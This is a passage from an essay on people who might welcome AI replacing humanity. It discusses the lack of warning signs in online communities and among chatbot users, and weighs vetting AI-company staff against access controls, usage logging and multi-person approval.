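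Online communities have fewer people who know a believer well enough to become alarmed and warn someone. The members of an efilist forum may never have met, and a believer who confides only in a chatbot has no friend who might notice the danger. In such cases, a parent, a doctor or the AI company may be the only ones who could give a warning.

### Vetting staff inside AI companies

A few employees of AI companies might do more harm than many outsiders, so vetting employees is worth considering. Because they are a small group, a test would wrongly flag fewer people. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom would deliberately release a dangerous model. The test from the earlier example would probably catch that person and wrongly flag about five others.

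No test exists for intentions. An employer can confirm who applicants are, whether their references are genuine and whether they have a history of violence or theft. It could also ask whether they would mind if AI replaced humanity, but a would-be saboteur could lie. Honest employees with unusual opinions would get into trouble instead, and their colleagues would learn to keep their own opinions quiet. This would be especially harmful in companies that need people to speak up about danger.

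Controls on what employees can do are more promising. A company can limit access to its most capable models, keep records of how staff use them, and require more than one person to approve a step that could cause serious harm. Banks apply similar rules to large payments without first identifying which clerks are dishonest. These controls work regardless of what employees believe, and they also protect against those who have been bribed, blackmailed or careless. Staff also need a safe way to report a colleague's conduct to someone outside their chain of command, in case that colleague is their manager.
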